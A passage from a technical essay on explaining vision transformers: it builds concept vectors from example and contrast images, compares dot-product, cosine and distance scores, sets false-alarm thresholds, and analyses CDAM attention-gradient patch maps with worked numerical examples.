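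Having more images doesn't solve everything. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that a classifier's normal can miss the concept's direction even with unlimited data. In one of their examples there are two coordinates, and the concept adds (1, 0). Each coordinate has independent noise of variance σ². Further noise moves both coordinates together along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Among all weight vectors of the form (1, w₂), the one whose output is least noisy has

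w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, w₂ = −0.5/0.6 ≈ −0.83. The best detector points along (1, −0.83), about 40° away from the concept. The second coordinate is unrelated to the concept, but subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first.

This helps detect stripes but makes a concept map misleading. For example, if the second coordinate measured how shiny a fabric is, a map based on w would mark shiny patches as evidence against stripes, even though shininess only helps to correct for noise.

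Pahde and colleagues correct this by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the latent vector, they predict the latent vector from the label, by minimising

Σ_k ‖l_k − t_k h − b‖²

where b is now a vector. The solution is h = cov(l, t)/var(t), which they call a pattern-CAV. For two sets of images it takes a familiar form. If a fraction p of all images are examples, the overall mean is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The examples deviate from it by (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) on average and the contrast images by −p(m₁ − m₀). The labels deviate from their own mean p by 1 − p and −p. Averaging the products gives

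cov(l, t) = p(1 − p)²(m₁ − m₀) + (1 − p)p²(m₁ − m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Since var(t) is also p(1 − p), the result is h = m₁ − m₀. The corrected CAV is simply the difference of averages.

Rescaling a coordinate also affects the two vectors differently. If one coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger, so does its entry in m₁ − m₀, but its weight in unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. A coordinate that carries most of the information about the concept can therefore have an entry close to zero in the CAV.

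To test the correction on real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands, and swapping body parts in synthetic pictures of birds. This gave them each image with and without the concept, and they took the difference between its two latent vectors as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of averages, m₁ − m₀, was closer to the true direction than the normal of a support vector machine was. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the "true direction" is itself a difference between images with and without the concept, which favours m₁ − m₀.

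A more independent test used the vectors to make a network ignore the timestamps. Before the correction, 62% of the relevance in VGG16's heat maps fell on the timestamp. After training against a classifier's normal, the share was still 54% to 60%, depending on the classifier. Training against the difference of averages reduced it to 26%. In two other convolutional networks, the choice of vector made almost no difference (28% against 29%, and 52% against 55%).

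Pahde and colleagues suggest that a classifier may be better when the goal is only to detect whether a concept is present. With ten to thirty example images, I expect little of that advantage to remain, because so few images give a poor estimate of the scatter matrix.

The difference of averages is therefore the better default for small sets of examples. A user with hundreds of examples can train a classifier to detect whether the concept is present and still use the difference of averages for the map.

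### Dot product, cosine and distance

The choice of g matters twice, because g ranks the images and its gradient determines the map. With u = l/‖l‖ and u_c = l_c/‖l_c‖ for the two vectors scaled to length 1, the options are:

| Score | Formula for g | Gradient with respect to l |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | l · l_c | l_c |
| Cosine | u · u_c | (u_c − g u)/‖l‖ |
| Negative squared L2 distance | −‖l − l_c‖² | 2(l_c − l) |

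The gradient of the dot product with respect to l is the concept vector for every image. Adding more of the concept to l therefore always raises the score, and so does lengthening l when it already points roughly in the concept vector's direction.

The gradient of the cosine is at right angles to l, so lengthening l does not change the cosine. The term −g u penalises whatever the image already has in large amounts. The gradient shrinks to zero as l lines up with l_c, so a perfect match gives an empty map. In the example with the plain average, the gradient is almost eight times longer for A, which has no stripes, than for B. The stripes entry of B's gradient is −0.0023, which has the wrong sign. B has 2 units of stripes to 9 of the common component, a higher ratio than the average's 2 to 10, so adding stripes turns it away from the average. A map based on this entry would tend to mark B's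 stripes as evidence against stripes.

L2 distance penalises any departure from l_c, including too much of the concept. B has exactly the average amount of stripes, so the stripes entry of its gradient is zero. L2 distance also makes little sense with a difference vector unless the user first subtracts m₀ from l, because otherwise it compares an image with a difference between images.

To avoid the problem of vanishing gradients, we can remove the concept and measure how far the score falls. If B loses its stripes and moves to (9, 0, 0), its cosine with the average drops from 1.000 to 0.981, so the stripes do raise the score. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of removal to explain why two images are similar, with models that include DINOv2 and DINOv3. A linear regression could reconstruct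 the similarity scores from these explanations with an R² above 0.87, for both cosine and negative L2 distance. The paper extracts its concepts automatically, not from a user's example images, but the removal step would work with any concept vector.

If all latent vectors have the same length, the three scores rank images identically for a given l_c, because

−‖l − l_c‖² = 2 l · l_c − ‖l‖² − ‖l_c‖²

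and only the dot product then varies. Vision transformers usually apply a layer normalisation to the final [CLS] token, which makes the lengths similar but not equal, since it also includes a learned rescaling and shift.

Where lengths do differ, only the image's length can affect the ranking, because the length of l_c multiplies every score by the same factor. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) makes the same point about search engines that compare one query with many documents. Whether length is informative depends on how the model was trained. In one of the paper's text models, scoring with document length raised retrieval quality from 27.3 to 33.4. In another, which had not learned to use length, it made the results worse. For a vision transformer, the user can check whether scoring with or without image length better separates left-out example images from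 contrast images.

The dot product with m₁ − m₀ is the safest combination of similarity score and concept vector for tracing a concept to patches. Its gradient does not shrink when an image matches the concept well, and it does not lower an image's score just because the image contains other things.

### Contrastive corpus attribution

Lin and colleagues combine cosine similarity with contrast images in a method they call contrastive corpus attribution. Their score is the average cosine with the example images minus the average cosine with the contrast images:

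g(l) = (1/n) Σ_k cos(l, l_k) − (1/N) Σ_j cos(l, l′_j)

This looks like a comparison with many separate images, but it is a dot product with a single vector. Let u_k and u′_j be the latent vectors of the example and contrast images, scaled to length 1. Each cosine is a dot product of two such vectors, cos(l, l_k) = u · u_k. Since u is the same in every term, it can move outside the sums:

g(l) = u · [(1/n) Σ_k u_k − (1/N) Σ_j u′_j]

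The bracket is the contrast direction c, which points from the average contrast image towards the average example. The method is again the difference of averages, taken after scaling every vector to length 1. Larger groups of examples get more weight. With twenty shirts and ten fish, for instance, shirts make up two thirds of the average example. To weight the groups equally, a user can average each one separately first and then average the results.

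Suppose, in the three-coordinate example, that every example image lies at (10, 2, 0) and every contrast image at (10, 0, 0). Then c is about (−0.019, 0.196, 0). B scores 0.024 and C 0.018, while A and the average other image both score −0.019, so all the striped images now rank above the others. The stripes entry of the gradient also no longer has the wrong sign. For B, it rises from −0.0023 to 0.0207. The gradient is (c − g u)/‖l‖, and the penalty term g u is small because g is now close to 0 instead of 1.

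Any standard attribution method can turn this score into a heat map. Lin and colleagues repeated their tests without the contrast images to find out what those images contribute. They also tested a version without any concept, which explains an image's similarity to its own latent vector. The table shows a classifier's average probability for the examples' class while the highest-ranked pixels are added back to a blurred image; higher is better. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the blurred image to the original, and GradientSHAP is a variant with random noise.

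| Attribution method and data | Similarity to the image itself | Example images only | Example and contrast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 0.362 | 0.377 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.403 | 0.355 | 0.386 |
| Integrated Gradients, X-rays | 0.631 | 0.653 | 0.807 |
| GradientSHAP, ImageNet | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.445 |
| GradientSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.508 |
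| GradientSHAP, X-rays | 0.691 | 0.729 | 0.788 |

Adding contrast images helped in every row. The ImageNet model was SimCLR, a self-supervised convolutional network. With Integrated Gradients, its score rose from 0.377 to 0.422, far more than the uncertainty of about 0.006 on each figure. CIFAR-10 (a collection of very small pictures) with Integrated Gradients was the only row where similarity to the image itself did best.

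In these tests, the explained image belonged to the same class as the examples, so its own latent vector already represented the concept well. Lin and colleagues also explained images from other classes, such as by looking for cat-like regions in a picture of a dog. This is closer to how people would use the method if they could choose any concept. In this setting, on X-rays with Integrated Gradients, similarity to the image's own vector scored 0.394, slightly worse than restoring pixels in random order (0.406). Using example images alone scored 0.609, and adding contrast images raised this to 0.647.

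Replacing cosine similarity with the dot product changed the results little. With Integrated Gradients, the full method's score fell from 0.422 to 0.415 on ImageNet and from 0.807 to 0.806 on X-rays. In these networks, the contrast images mattered much more than the choice of similarity measure.

Lin and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer, CLIP's ViT-B/32. CLIP places images and captions in the same latent space, so a caption can replace the example images. They contrasted captions of the form "This is a photo of a P" with either one other caption or the names of about a hundred other classes. They made the heat maps with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes. They used 20,000 masks per image.

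In a portrait of an astronaut, the method could pick out either the woman's face or the rocket behind her. In a street scene it separated a bicycle from a car, and it found zebras with either "zebra" or "stripes" as the caption. Most maps based on similarity to the image itself were scattered. In a picture of a mountain, for example, the highest and lowest values were spread over both the mountain and the clouds.

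The contrast captions probably matter even more here than contrast images do elsewhere. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's captions and images lie in separate regions of the latent space, with centres 0.82 apart for vectors of length 1. Every caption's vector includes this offset, and subtracting one caption's vector from another's largely cancels it.

The CLIP experiment covers only a few pictures and has no numerical score. It also used captions and masking, whereas CDAM uses example images and gradients. The experiment shows that a contrast direction can locate concepts in a vision transformer, but not how often it succeeds.

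### Setting a threshold

The user can't tell whether a score of 4, or of 0.024, indicates that the concept is present without knowing the scores of images that lack the concept. The contrast images provide this comparison, as long as the user leaves some of them out when building l_c.

Suppose the user scores N such images and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. If a new image without the concept comes from the same pool, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore

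k/(N + 1)

With 199 contrast images and the tenth-highest score as the threshold, the false alarm rate is 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any choice of g. With only 30 contrast images, even the strictest threshold, the highest score, gives a false alarm rate of 1/31, or about 3%.

Reusing the images that built the vector makes the concept look much easier to detect than it is. With l_c = m₁ − m₀, the gap between the average scores of the two sets is exactly ‖m₁ − m₀‖², and its expected value is

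‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² + tr(Σ)/n + tr(Σ₀)/N

Only the first term reflects the concept. If the concept has length 0.3, both spreads are 1.0, and each set has ten images, the average gap is 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.29. For new images, it would be 0.09.

The threshold also needs cleaner contrast images than the concept vector does. If 5% of the 199 images contain stripes, these ten or so images are likely to score highest, and the threshold ends up among their scores. The user should look through the highest-scoring contrast images and remove any with visible stripes. Images without stripes should stay, however high they score, because they are genuine false alarms.

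The user can estimate what fraction of striped images the threshold misses by counting the left-out example images that score below it. This estimate is rough for small sets. If eight of ten examples pass, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

Even a good threshold can produce mostly false alarms when the concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs have stripes, a threshold with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 8 of those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so only 8 of about 58 flagged photographs have stripes. A stricter threshold helps, but setting one requires more contrast images.

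The false alarm rate applies only to images like those used to set the threshold. If the threshold was set on random photographs and the user searches a catalogue of shirts, far more than 5% of plain shirts may score above it, especially if the examples were striped shirts. It is better to set the threshold with contrast images from the same catalogue. If the concept covers only a small part of an image, the image may score below any reasonable threshold, and scoring it by its best-matching patch can work better.

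## Attributing the similarity to image patches through the last attention layer

A high similarity score suggests that an image contains stripes but doesn't show where they are. CDAM traces the score back to the patches at the last attention layer, after which the patch tokens no longer influence the image's latent vector.

### The algorithm

For one image and one concept vector, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the model and keep the tokens T_i that enter the last attention layer, after the layer normalisation at the start of that block.
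2. Take the image's latent vector l and compute the similarity score g = l · l_c.
3. Backpropagate from g to those tokens. Each patch gets a gradient ∂g/∂T_i with as many coordinates as its token (384 in ViT-S/8).
4. Compute S_i = T_i · ∂g/∂T_i for every patch.
5. Arrange the scores in the patch grid, leaving out [CLS] and any other token without a patch, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

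Brocki and colleagues draw positive scores in orange and negative ones in blue.

The dot product in step 4 is the rate at which g changes when a token becomes longer without changing direction. If making T_i 1% longer raises g by 0.02, then S_i = 2.

This explains why the tokens have to be normalised. Brocki and colleagues mention in a footnote that normalised tokens gave "far better results" than unnormalised ones, but give no reason. Layer normalisation turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Making an unnormalised patch token longer therefore changes nothing after the normalisation, so S_i would be zero for every patch, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that the product of input and gradient vanishes as this constant goes to zero.

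This mistake is easy to make because the project's code page, *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM)*, describes the tokens as those entering the final transformer block, which a programmer could take to mean the unnormalised ones. It is also hard to notice, because the resulting scores would be almost pure rounding error but would still look like a map after the usual rescaling to the brightest patch. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with their method for tracing a score back through a network, and added a check that stops the program if any normalisation layer is not handled specially.

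Taking the patch tokens after the last block does not work either, because l does not depend on them and their gradients are therefore zero. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, from the image-classification library MMPretrain, warns users about this. For vision transformers, pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision* recommends the first normalisation layer of the last block, which CDAM also uses.

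### Smooth and Integrated CDAM

Brocki and colleagues also propose two variants that average over altered tokens. Smooth CDAM makes many copies of the tokens entering the last attention layer, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the resulting maps. Integrated CDAM scales the tokens up in steps from zero to their full size, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the full-size tokens.

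In the earlier example of s = a² + b at a = 3, the gradient with respect to a is 6, so gradient times input credits a with 18, although a contributes only 9. Integration instead uses the average gradient along the path from a = 0 to a = 3. The gradient rises linearly from 0 to 6 along this path, so its average is 3, which gives the correct credit of 3 × 3 = 9.

Both variants use 50 passes. Since only the last block's tokens change, a program can run the first eleven blocks once and store the result. Each pass then runs only the last of the twelve blocks, forwards and backwards, so all 50 take roughly as much computation as ten runs of the whole network. A plain map adds very little computation to the single run that l requires anyway. Brocki and colleagues advise starting with the plain version and using the smooth one if fidelity to the model matters most.

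### What a patch's score consists of

The map's formula has a simple closed form for a single attention head without biases. Let s_i = q_CLS · k_i/√d_k be the attention logit of patch i, the number that enters the softmax. Let V_i be the patch's value vector, and let z be the head's output, the attention-weighted sum of all the values:

z = Σ_m A_m V_m

The rest of the block adds z to [CLS] and processes the sum into l, which is used to compute g. Let u be the gradient of g at z, which points in the direction where a small change in z would increase the similarity fastest. The dot product V_i · u then measures how much the content of patch i tends to increase the similarity to the concept.

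The model computes both a value and a key from each patch token, so the patch affects z through both. Suppose T_i becomes longer by a small fraction ε. Its value grows by εV_i, which changes z by εA_iV_i. Its logit grows by εs_i, which changes every attention weight, because the weights must still sum to 1. The derivatives of the softmax are

∂A_i/∂s_i = A_i(1 − A_i) and ∂A_m/∂s_i = −A_m A_i for every other token m.

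Patch i gains attention and all others lose some. The combined effect on z is

εs_i [A_i V_i − A_i Σ_m A_m V_m] = εs_i A_i (V_i − z)

Adding both effects, taking the dot product with u and dividing by ε gives

S_i = A_i [V_i · u + s_i (V_i − z) · u]

We can call A_i V_i · u the content term, since it depends on what the patch contributes at its current attention weight, and A_i s_i (V_i − z) · u the competition term, since it compares the patch with everything else [CLS] attends to. Real models also have biases, but the formula still holds if V_i and s_i exclude the value and key biases.

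Both terms contain A_i, so a patch with almost no attention from [CLS] scores almost zero, whatever it shows. This holds even when the logit is very negative, because A_i shrinks exponentially while s_i grows only linearly in magnitude.

Brocki and colleagues observed this pattern in all their experiments but wrote that they had no theoretical argument for it. They thought the pattern required the derivative of the attention weights to be zero, and saw no reason why it should be. The derivative doesn't have to be zero, because it is proportional to A_i. Their simplified formula, S_i = A_i V_i · u, contains only the content term, so it is not quite what their algorithm computes. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) is more careful about a similar formula for models that process images and text. It treats attention as a gate on one main path of the gradient and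 notes that the exact gradient has further terms through the keys.

### Why a striped patch can score negative

Suppose a picture has three patches: a zebra's flank, its faintly striped leg, and some grass. Their logits are s = (2, 1, 0), and the dot products of their value vectors with the "stripes" direction u are V · u = (2, 0.5, −1). For simplicity, this example omits [CLS]'s attention to itself.

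The softmax gives A = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), so

z · u = 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 0.5 − 0.090 × 1 = 1.36

For the leg, the formula gives

S = 0.245 × [0.5 + 1 × (0.5 − 1.36)] = −0.09

The last column of the table shows how much z · u would fall if the patch were missing and its attention went to the other two in proportion to their weights.

| Patch | Attention A_i | Content V_i · u | Content term | Competition term | S_i | Fall in z · u without the patch |
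|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.665 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 2.18 | 1.27 |
| Leg | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.21 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Grass | 0.090 | −1 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.23 |

The leg and the grass get the same score, so they would have the same shade of blue. But the grass pushes away from the concept, while the leg pushes towards it and scores negative only because it draws attention away from the flank. Without the flank, the same formula would give the leg +0.66.

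Brocki and colleagues call negative scores counter-evidence. This is accurate in the sense that z · u would rise from 1.36 to 1.64 without the leg. But a user looking for stripes could easily conclude that the blue leg has no stripes. A negative score may only mean that a patch has less of the concept than the other patches to which [CLS] attends.

The competition term has a more serious defect. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the attention weights, z and g unchanged, but it changes the map:

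| Logits | Flank | Leg | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 3) | 3.45 | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.18 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| (−1, −2, −3) | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

In the last row, even the grass counts as evidence for stripes. Such a shift can arise if all the patch tokens share a component that raises or lowers their match with the [CLS] query. The map depends on the shift because gradient times input measures contributions relative to a token of zeros, which has a logit of zero. The model may never encounter such a token. I don't know how large these shifts are in DINO models, but a user can check by printing the logits.

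If the three patch tokens grow from zero to full size while the query stays fixed, integrated CDAM gives scores of 1.49 for the flank, 0.07 for the leg and −0.19 for the grass. These scores add up to z · u = 1.36, as they should, whereas the plain scores add up to 2.00. But the leg's score is now slightly positive, so this variant does not settle its sign either. A pale patch can change colour depending on the variant, so only strongly coloured patches support much interpretation.

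### Holding the attention weights constant

Treating the attention weights as constants during backpropagation removes the competition term. In PyTorch, this takes one call to `detach`. The scores then become A_i V_i · u, the simplified formula of Brocki and colleagues. In the example, the flank scores 1.33, the leg 0.12 and the grass −0.09. A shift in all the logits no longer affects the scores, and the sign of a single-head score depends only on the patch's content.

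Mehri and colleagues tested this change as part of LibraGrad, which alters only the backward pass. Their best method combines gradients from all layers to explain a class logit. On EVA2-S, a small vision transformer, they hid the highest-ranked parts of each image first and measured how much the classifier's accuracy dropped. The method scored 71.7, but only 65.2 when they let gradients through the attention weights again. Its agreement with the true outlines of objects also fell, from 79.4 to 72.2.

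*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) splits the gradient of every layer in much the same way. One part treats quantities such as attention weights as fixed, and the other captures how they change with the input. DAVE drops the second part because small changes to an image can make it fluctuate strongly. On a DINO model with 16-pixel patches, 83.4% of the weight in DAVE's maps fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 70.0% for ordinary gradient times input. However, DAVE also averages over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, so the improvement can't be credited to the fixed attention weights alone.

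Nishankar and colleagues' method divides a model's output among the parts of the input, and ideally the shares add up to the output. With fixed attention weights, the shares added up to 0.82 of the output. With a rule that also passes credit through the softmax, they added up to only 0.29, but the resulting maps located objects better on the standard model ViT-B.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to keep the path through the softmax. They argue that fixing the attention weights discards potentially crucial information about why a model attends where it does, and that the ordinary gradient often loses this information too. For example, if two positions each receive half the attention and carry the same value, then V_i − z is zero for both, and the competition term vanishes. To address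 this, they flatten the softmax during backpropagation, which they tested on language models.

This special case doesn't harm a concept map, because when all the attention falls on equally striped patches, the content term marks every one of them. Competition matters most when attention is split between unlike things, such as a zebra and an elephant, which is also when a user most needs a clear map.

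None of these experiments used concepts defined by example images, but I would still use the content term by default because it shows more directly where the concept is. The full gradient is better for estimating whether the similarity would fall without a patch, although the shift problem makes it unreliable for that too. Computing both maps takes one extra backward pass through a single block. A patch that is negative in the full map but positive with fixed attention matches the concept, but another patch matches it better.

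### The normalisation after the attention layer

Starting from normalised tokens removes only one layer normalisation from the gradient's path. Another comes before the last block's MLP, and models like DINO apply a final one to [CLS], which partly undoes an advantage of the dot product.

At l itself, the gradient of the dot product is l_c for every image. One step further back, before the final normalisation, it is approximately

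(1/σ) [l_c − (l · l_c/d) l]

Here σ is the spread of the [CLS] token's coordinates before the normalisation, and d is the number of coordinates. For simplicity, the formula ignores the learned rescaling and shift and assumes that the coordinates of l_c average zero. It closely resembles the gradient of the cosine because, in both cases, the length of the unnormalised token does not affect the result. If l equals l_c, then l · l_c = d and the gradient is zero. An image that almost perfectly matches a plain average of the examples can therefore produce a faint map with misleading signs.

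Subtracting the average of the contrast images reduces the problem, since l · l_c is then usually much smaller. Another remedy is to treat σ as a constant during backpropagation, which makes the gradient l_c/σ. Mehri and colleagues do this at every layer normalisation. In their tests on EVA2-S, removing this change lowered the deletion score from 71.7 to 49.9, a much bigger loss than from removing their change to attention. The effect on CDAM is probably smaller, because it backpropagates through only two normalisations, whereas their method backpropagates through every one in the network.

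Nishankar and colleagues also held the denominator of the cosine similarity constant, because the contributions would otherwise add up to zero. They explained the similarity between the latent vectors of an image and its mirror image, a score that needs no class label. With this rule, a method built for class scores can also explain a similarity score.

### Several heads

With several heads, as in ViT-S/8, the contributions simply add up:

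S_i = Σ_h A_i^h [V_i^h · u^h + s_i^h (V_i^h − z^h) · u^h]

The superscript h marks the quantities of head h, and u^h is the gradient of g with respect to that head's output. Attention weights are never negative, so a patch whose average attention is close to zero receives little attention in every head, and its score is again close to zero.

However, S_i is not proportional to the average attention. Suppose there are two heads and two patches. The first patch has an attention weight of 0.2 in head 1 and none in head 2, and the second patch has the reverse. Both average 0.1, so they look identical in the attention map. If V · u is 3 for the first patch in head 1 and −1 for the second patch in head 2, their content terms are 0.6 and −0.2, so one patch is orange and the other blue.

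A different concept vector changes u^h but not the attention weights, so it can reverse the colours. This is how CDAM distinguishes concepts even though the attention map is the same for all of them. But no concept vector can brighten a patch that no head attends to.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a related method that multiplies each token's sensitivity to a concept by its attention from [CLS] as a separate step. CDAM doesn't need this step because the gradient at the last attention layer already contains the attention weight.

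### Adding and subtracting maps

The concept vector l_c affects S_i only through u. With the dot product as the similarity score, u = Jᵀl_c, where J is the matrix of derivatives of l with respect to z. J depends on the image but not on the concept. Since S_i is linear in u, it is also linear in l_c, which is why a plain map splits into a part common to all concepts and a part specific to each concept.

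A contrast map is therefore the map for the average example image minus the map for the average contrast image. Suppose a patch of sky scores 5.0 for m₁ and 4.8 for m₀, and a patch on a zebra's flank scores 3.0 and 1.0. The map for m₁ alone is brightest in the sky, but the contrast map is brightest on the flank, which scores 2.0 compared with 0.2 for the sky. The subtraction has to use the raw scores, because rescaling each map to its own maximum puts the maps in different units.

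Linearity also helps to find out why a patch lights up. Since m₁ is the average of the n example vectors l_k,

S_i(m₁) = (1/n) Σ_k S_i(l_k)

The map for thirty zebra images is thus the average of thirty maps, one for each example. If a few close-ups of wrinkled skin cause most of an unexpected bright spot, the user can see this in the individual maps and remove or replace those images.

To try many concepts on one picture, a user can compute a map for each of the 384 coordinates of l and reuse them. Each concept map is a weighted sum of these maps, with the entries of l_c as the weights, so a new concept requires no further backpropagation. For 784 patches, the user stores about 301,000 numbers.

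This also holds for Integrated CDAM, and for Smooth CDAM if every map uses the same random noise. With cosine similarity, the map is linear in the concept vector scaled to length 1, so the contrast direction of Lin and colleagues can be split in the same way.

### Hammers, zebras, stripes and tails

For most of their concepts, Brocki and colleagues used thirty example images, drawn at random from one ImageNet class, and no contrast images.

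In a picture of several tools, the "hammer" concept highlighted the hammer, but also the wooden handles of screwdrivers and the top of a ratchet. Other tools and parts were blue. Brocki and colleagues consider the handles and the ratchet relevant to the concept, which is plausible, since hammers often have wooden handles and the top of a ratchet looks somewhat like a hammer's head. The screwdriver handles may be highlighted because the concept consists of whatever the thirty hammer photographs share, and many of them presumably show wood. A user could test this by making separate maps from wooden-handled and metal-handled hammers. If only the wooden-handled set highlights the screwdriver handles, the choice of examples is the cause.

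The "zebra" concept highlighted part of an elephant's trunk, apparently because of its wrinkles, and the same part scored negative for "african elephant". Together, the two maps are more convincing evidence than either alone that the model confused the wrinkles with stripes. However, if [CLS] also attends to the ears and they match "african elephant" better, the trunk could score negative merely because it competes with them for attention. Holding the attention weights constant would distinguish the two explanations.

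Both concepts correspond to ImageNet classes, and DINO was trained on ImageNet pictures, though without their labels. The ten pictures of stripes came from outside ImageNet, so they are a better test of a user-defined concept. The zebra and the cheetah in that test make a good comparison because both have bold dark marks on a light coat, yet the map marked only the zebra. Brocki and colleagues also used ten images to define "tail", a body part that varies far more in shape and usually takes up little of the picture.

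All of these concept results are qualitative. They consist of a handful of pictures, with no count of how often the map misses the concept or marks something else. CDAM did well at telling classes apart in the numerical benchmarks, but those covered only maps of class scores. The examples are still good evidence that the method can locate a user-defined concept from ten to thirty images.

### Dependence on attention

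Every score contains A_i, so a concept map shares the strengths and weaknesses of the attention map. Its strength is that it is clean. In an early version of the paper, which used class scores, 84% of patches scored below 5% of their image's maximum, compared with 54% in the attention maps.

The weakness is that [CLS] may give little or no attention weight to the patches that show the concept. With 784 patches, the average weight is about 0.0013. Suppose each patch of a striped tie in a portrait has a weight of 0.0001 and V · u = 10, while each patch of the face has a weight of 0.01 and V · u = 0.5. With fixed attention weights, each tie patch scores 0.001 and each face patch scores 0.005, so the face is five times as bright even though the tie matches the concept twenty times as well.

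A blank or misplaced map is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing. To see which patches would matter if [CLS] attended to them all equally, the user can divide the single-head content term by A_i or, with several heads, sum V_i^h · u^h over the heads without the attention weights. This map is likely to be noisier because it includes patches whose values training did little to make useful.

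Brocki and colleagues also tried CDAM on other models and concluded that the quality of the attention map strongly influences the result. Patch size also matters, because a model with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of only 14 × 14, so a thin tail may share every patch with the background. Some models attend strongly to a few patches with little local content, and CDAM can highlight those patches. Others, such as SigLIP, have no [CLS] token, so the method needs changes to run on them.

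### The blocks that the map does not explain

CDAM explains only the last of the twelve attention layers in ViT-S/8. It treats the tokens entering that layer as given, although the eleven earlier blocks have already mixed information between the patches. A patch of grass next to a zebra may by then carry information about the zebra. If the map highlights that patch for "stripes", it may describe the last layer correctly and still point to the wrong pixels. Brocki and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not attribute relevance directly to the input.

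The [CLS] token also collects information throughout those eleven blocks. That information reaches l directly, because the last block only adds z to what [CLS] already contains. The patch scores leave out any similarity that arises this way. For example, if [CLS] had already gathered everything about the stripes by the tenth block, g could be high while the map stayed nearly blank.

The user can measure this gap with one more pass through the last block, replacing z with its average over the contrast images and computing g again. If g falls from 10 to 2, most of what sets the image apart passes through the last attention layer, and the map is worth studying. If g falls only to 9, the map, even if it looks sharp, describes a minor part of the similarity.

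Methods that go back through all the blocks avoid this gap. The methods of Nishankar and colleagues and of Wróbel and colleagues both produce pixel-level maps, and either could start from g instead of a class score. However, they have to make approximations at every block, and the published tests provide little evidence about concepts that a user defines with a few images. CDAM does not go back through the earlier blocks, so its formula is short enough to check by hand.

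## Locating the concept by comparing patch tokens with it

Instead of tracing the similarity score back through the last attention layer, a user can leave the image's vector out and compare each patch token with the concept vector:

S_i = T_i · l_c

Here T_i is the patch token after the last block and the final layer normalisation, so it has gone through the same steps as l. The scores form a concept map as before, and cosine similarity can replace the dot product. The method needs one forward pass and no gradients, and each further concept takes only 784 dot products. It also works on models without a [CLS] token, such as SigLIP, if the concept vector comes from the examples' patch tokens.

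### Resemblance and contribution

A patch-similarity map shows whether a patch's vector resembles the concept, while CDAM estimates whether the patch made the image's vector resemble it. The two differ most for patches that [CLS] hardly attends to. In the earlier example of a portrait with a striped tie, the face was brighter than the tie in the CDAM map because CDAM multiplies every score by an attention weight. Patch similarity doesn't use this weight, so the tie can be the brightest region in the map.

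This helps a user who wants to know whether the model represents stripes anywhere in the image. But a bright tie misleads a user who wants to know why g is high, because almost nothing passes from the tie to [CLS] in the last layer.

Patch similarity also avoids CDAM's competition term, so the zebra's faintly striped leg doesn't get a negative score, and a uniform shift in the last layer's attention logits doesn't change the map.

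The two methods are more closely related than they look. With a single head and fixed attention weights, CDAM's score is A_i V_i · u. The value V_i is the token entering the layer multiplied by a learned matrix W_V, so

V_i · u = (W_V T_i) · u = T_i · (W_Vᵀ u)

CDAM therefore also compares each patch token with a vector, W_Vᵀ u, then multiplies the result by the attention weight. This vector is the concept, translated by the model's weights into the coordinates that patch tokens use at that layer. Patch similarity omits both the attention weight and the translation, and omitting the translation can cause more trouble.

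### A concept vector made from patches

Suppose a model's tokens have two coordinates. Its patch tokens record stripes in the second coordinate, and W_V moves them to the first on the way to [CLS]. A concept vector for stripes made from [CLS] is then (1, 0). With this vector, a striped patch at (0.2, 3) scores 0.2 and a plain patch at (0.6, 0) scores 0.6, so the map marks the plain patch. With the translated vector (0, 1), the striped patch scores 3 and the plain patch scores 0.

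Real models may well do something similar. The original DINO loss depends only on [CLS], so training doesn't push the patch tokens that leave the last block to use the same coordinates as [CLS]. The patch loss in DINOv2 trains these tokens directly, but doesn't require them to match [CLS] either. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) computed separate concept vectors for [CLS] and for patches because they think the two lie in distinct spaces.

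One remedy is to build the concept vector from patch tokens too. Elisha and colleagues do this for vision transformers by outlining the concept with an automatic segmentation model, keeping only the patch tokens that overlap the outlined area, and averaging them. They take the tokens from an intermediate layer to balance spatial detail and abstract content.

For a texture, the user can do without outlines. If ten example images show nothing but stripes, all 7,840 of their patches are examples. They are not 7,840 independent examples, though. Suppose the average patch token varies between images with a spread of 0.5, and tokens vary within an image with a spread of 1.0. Treating the patches within an image as independent, the typical error of the overall average is

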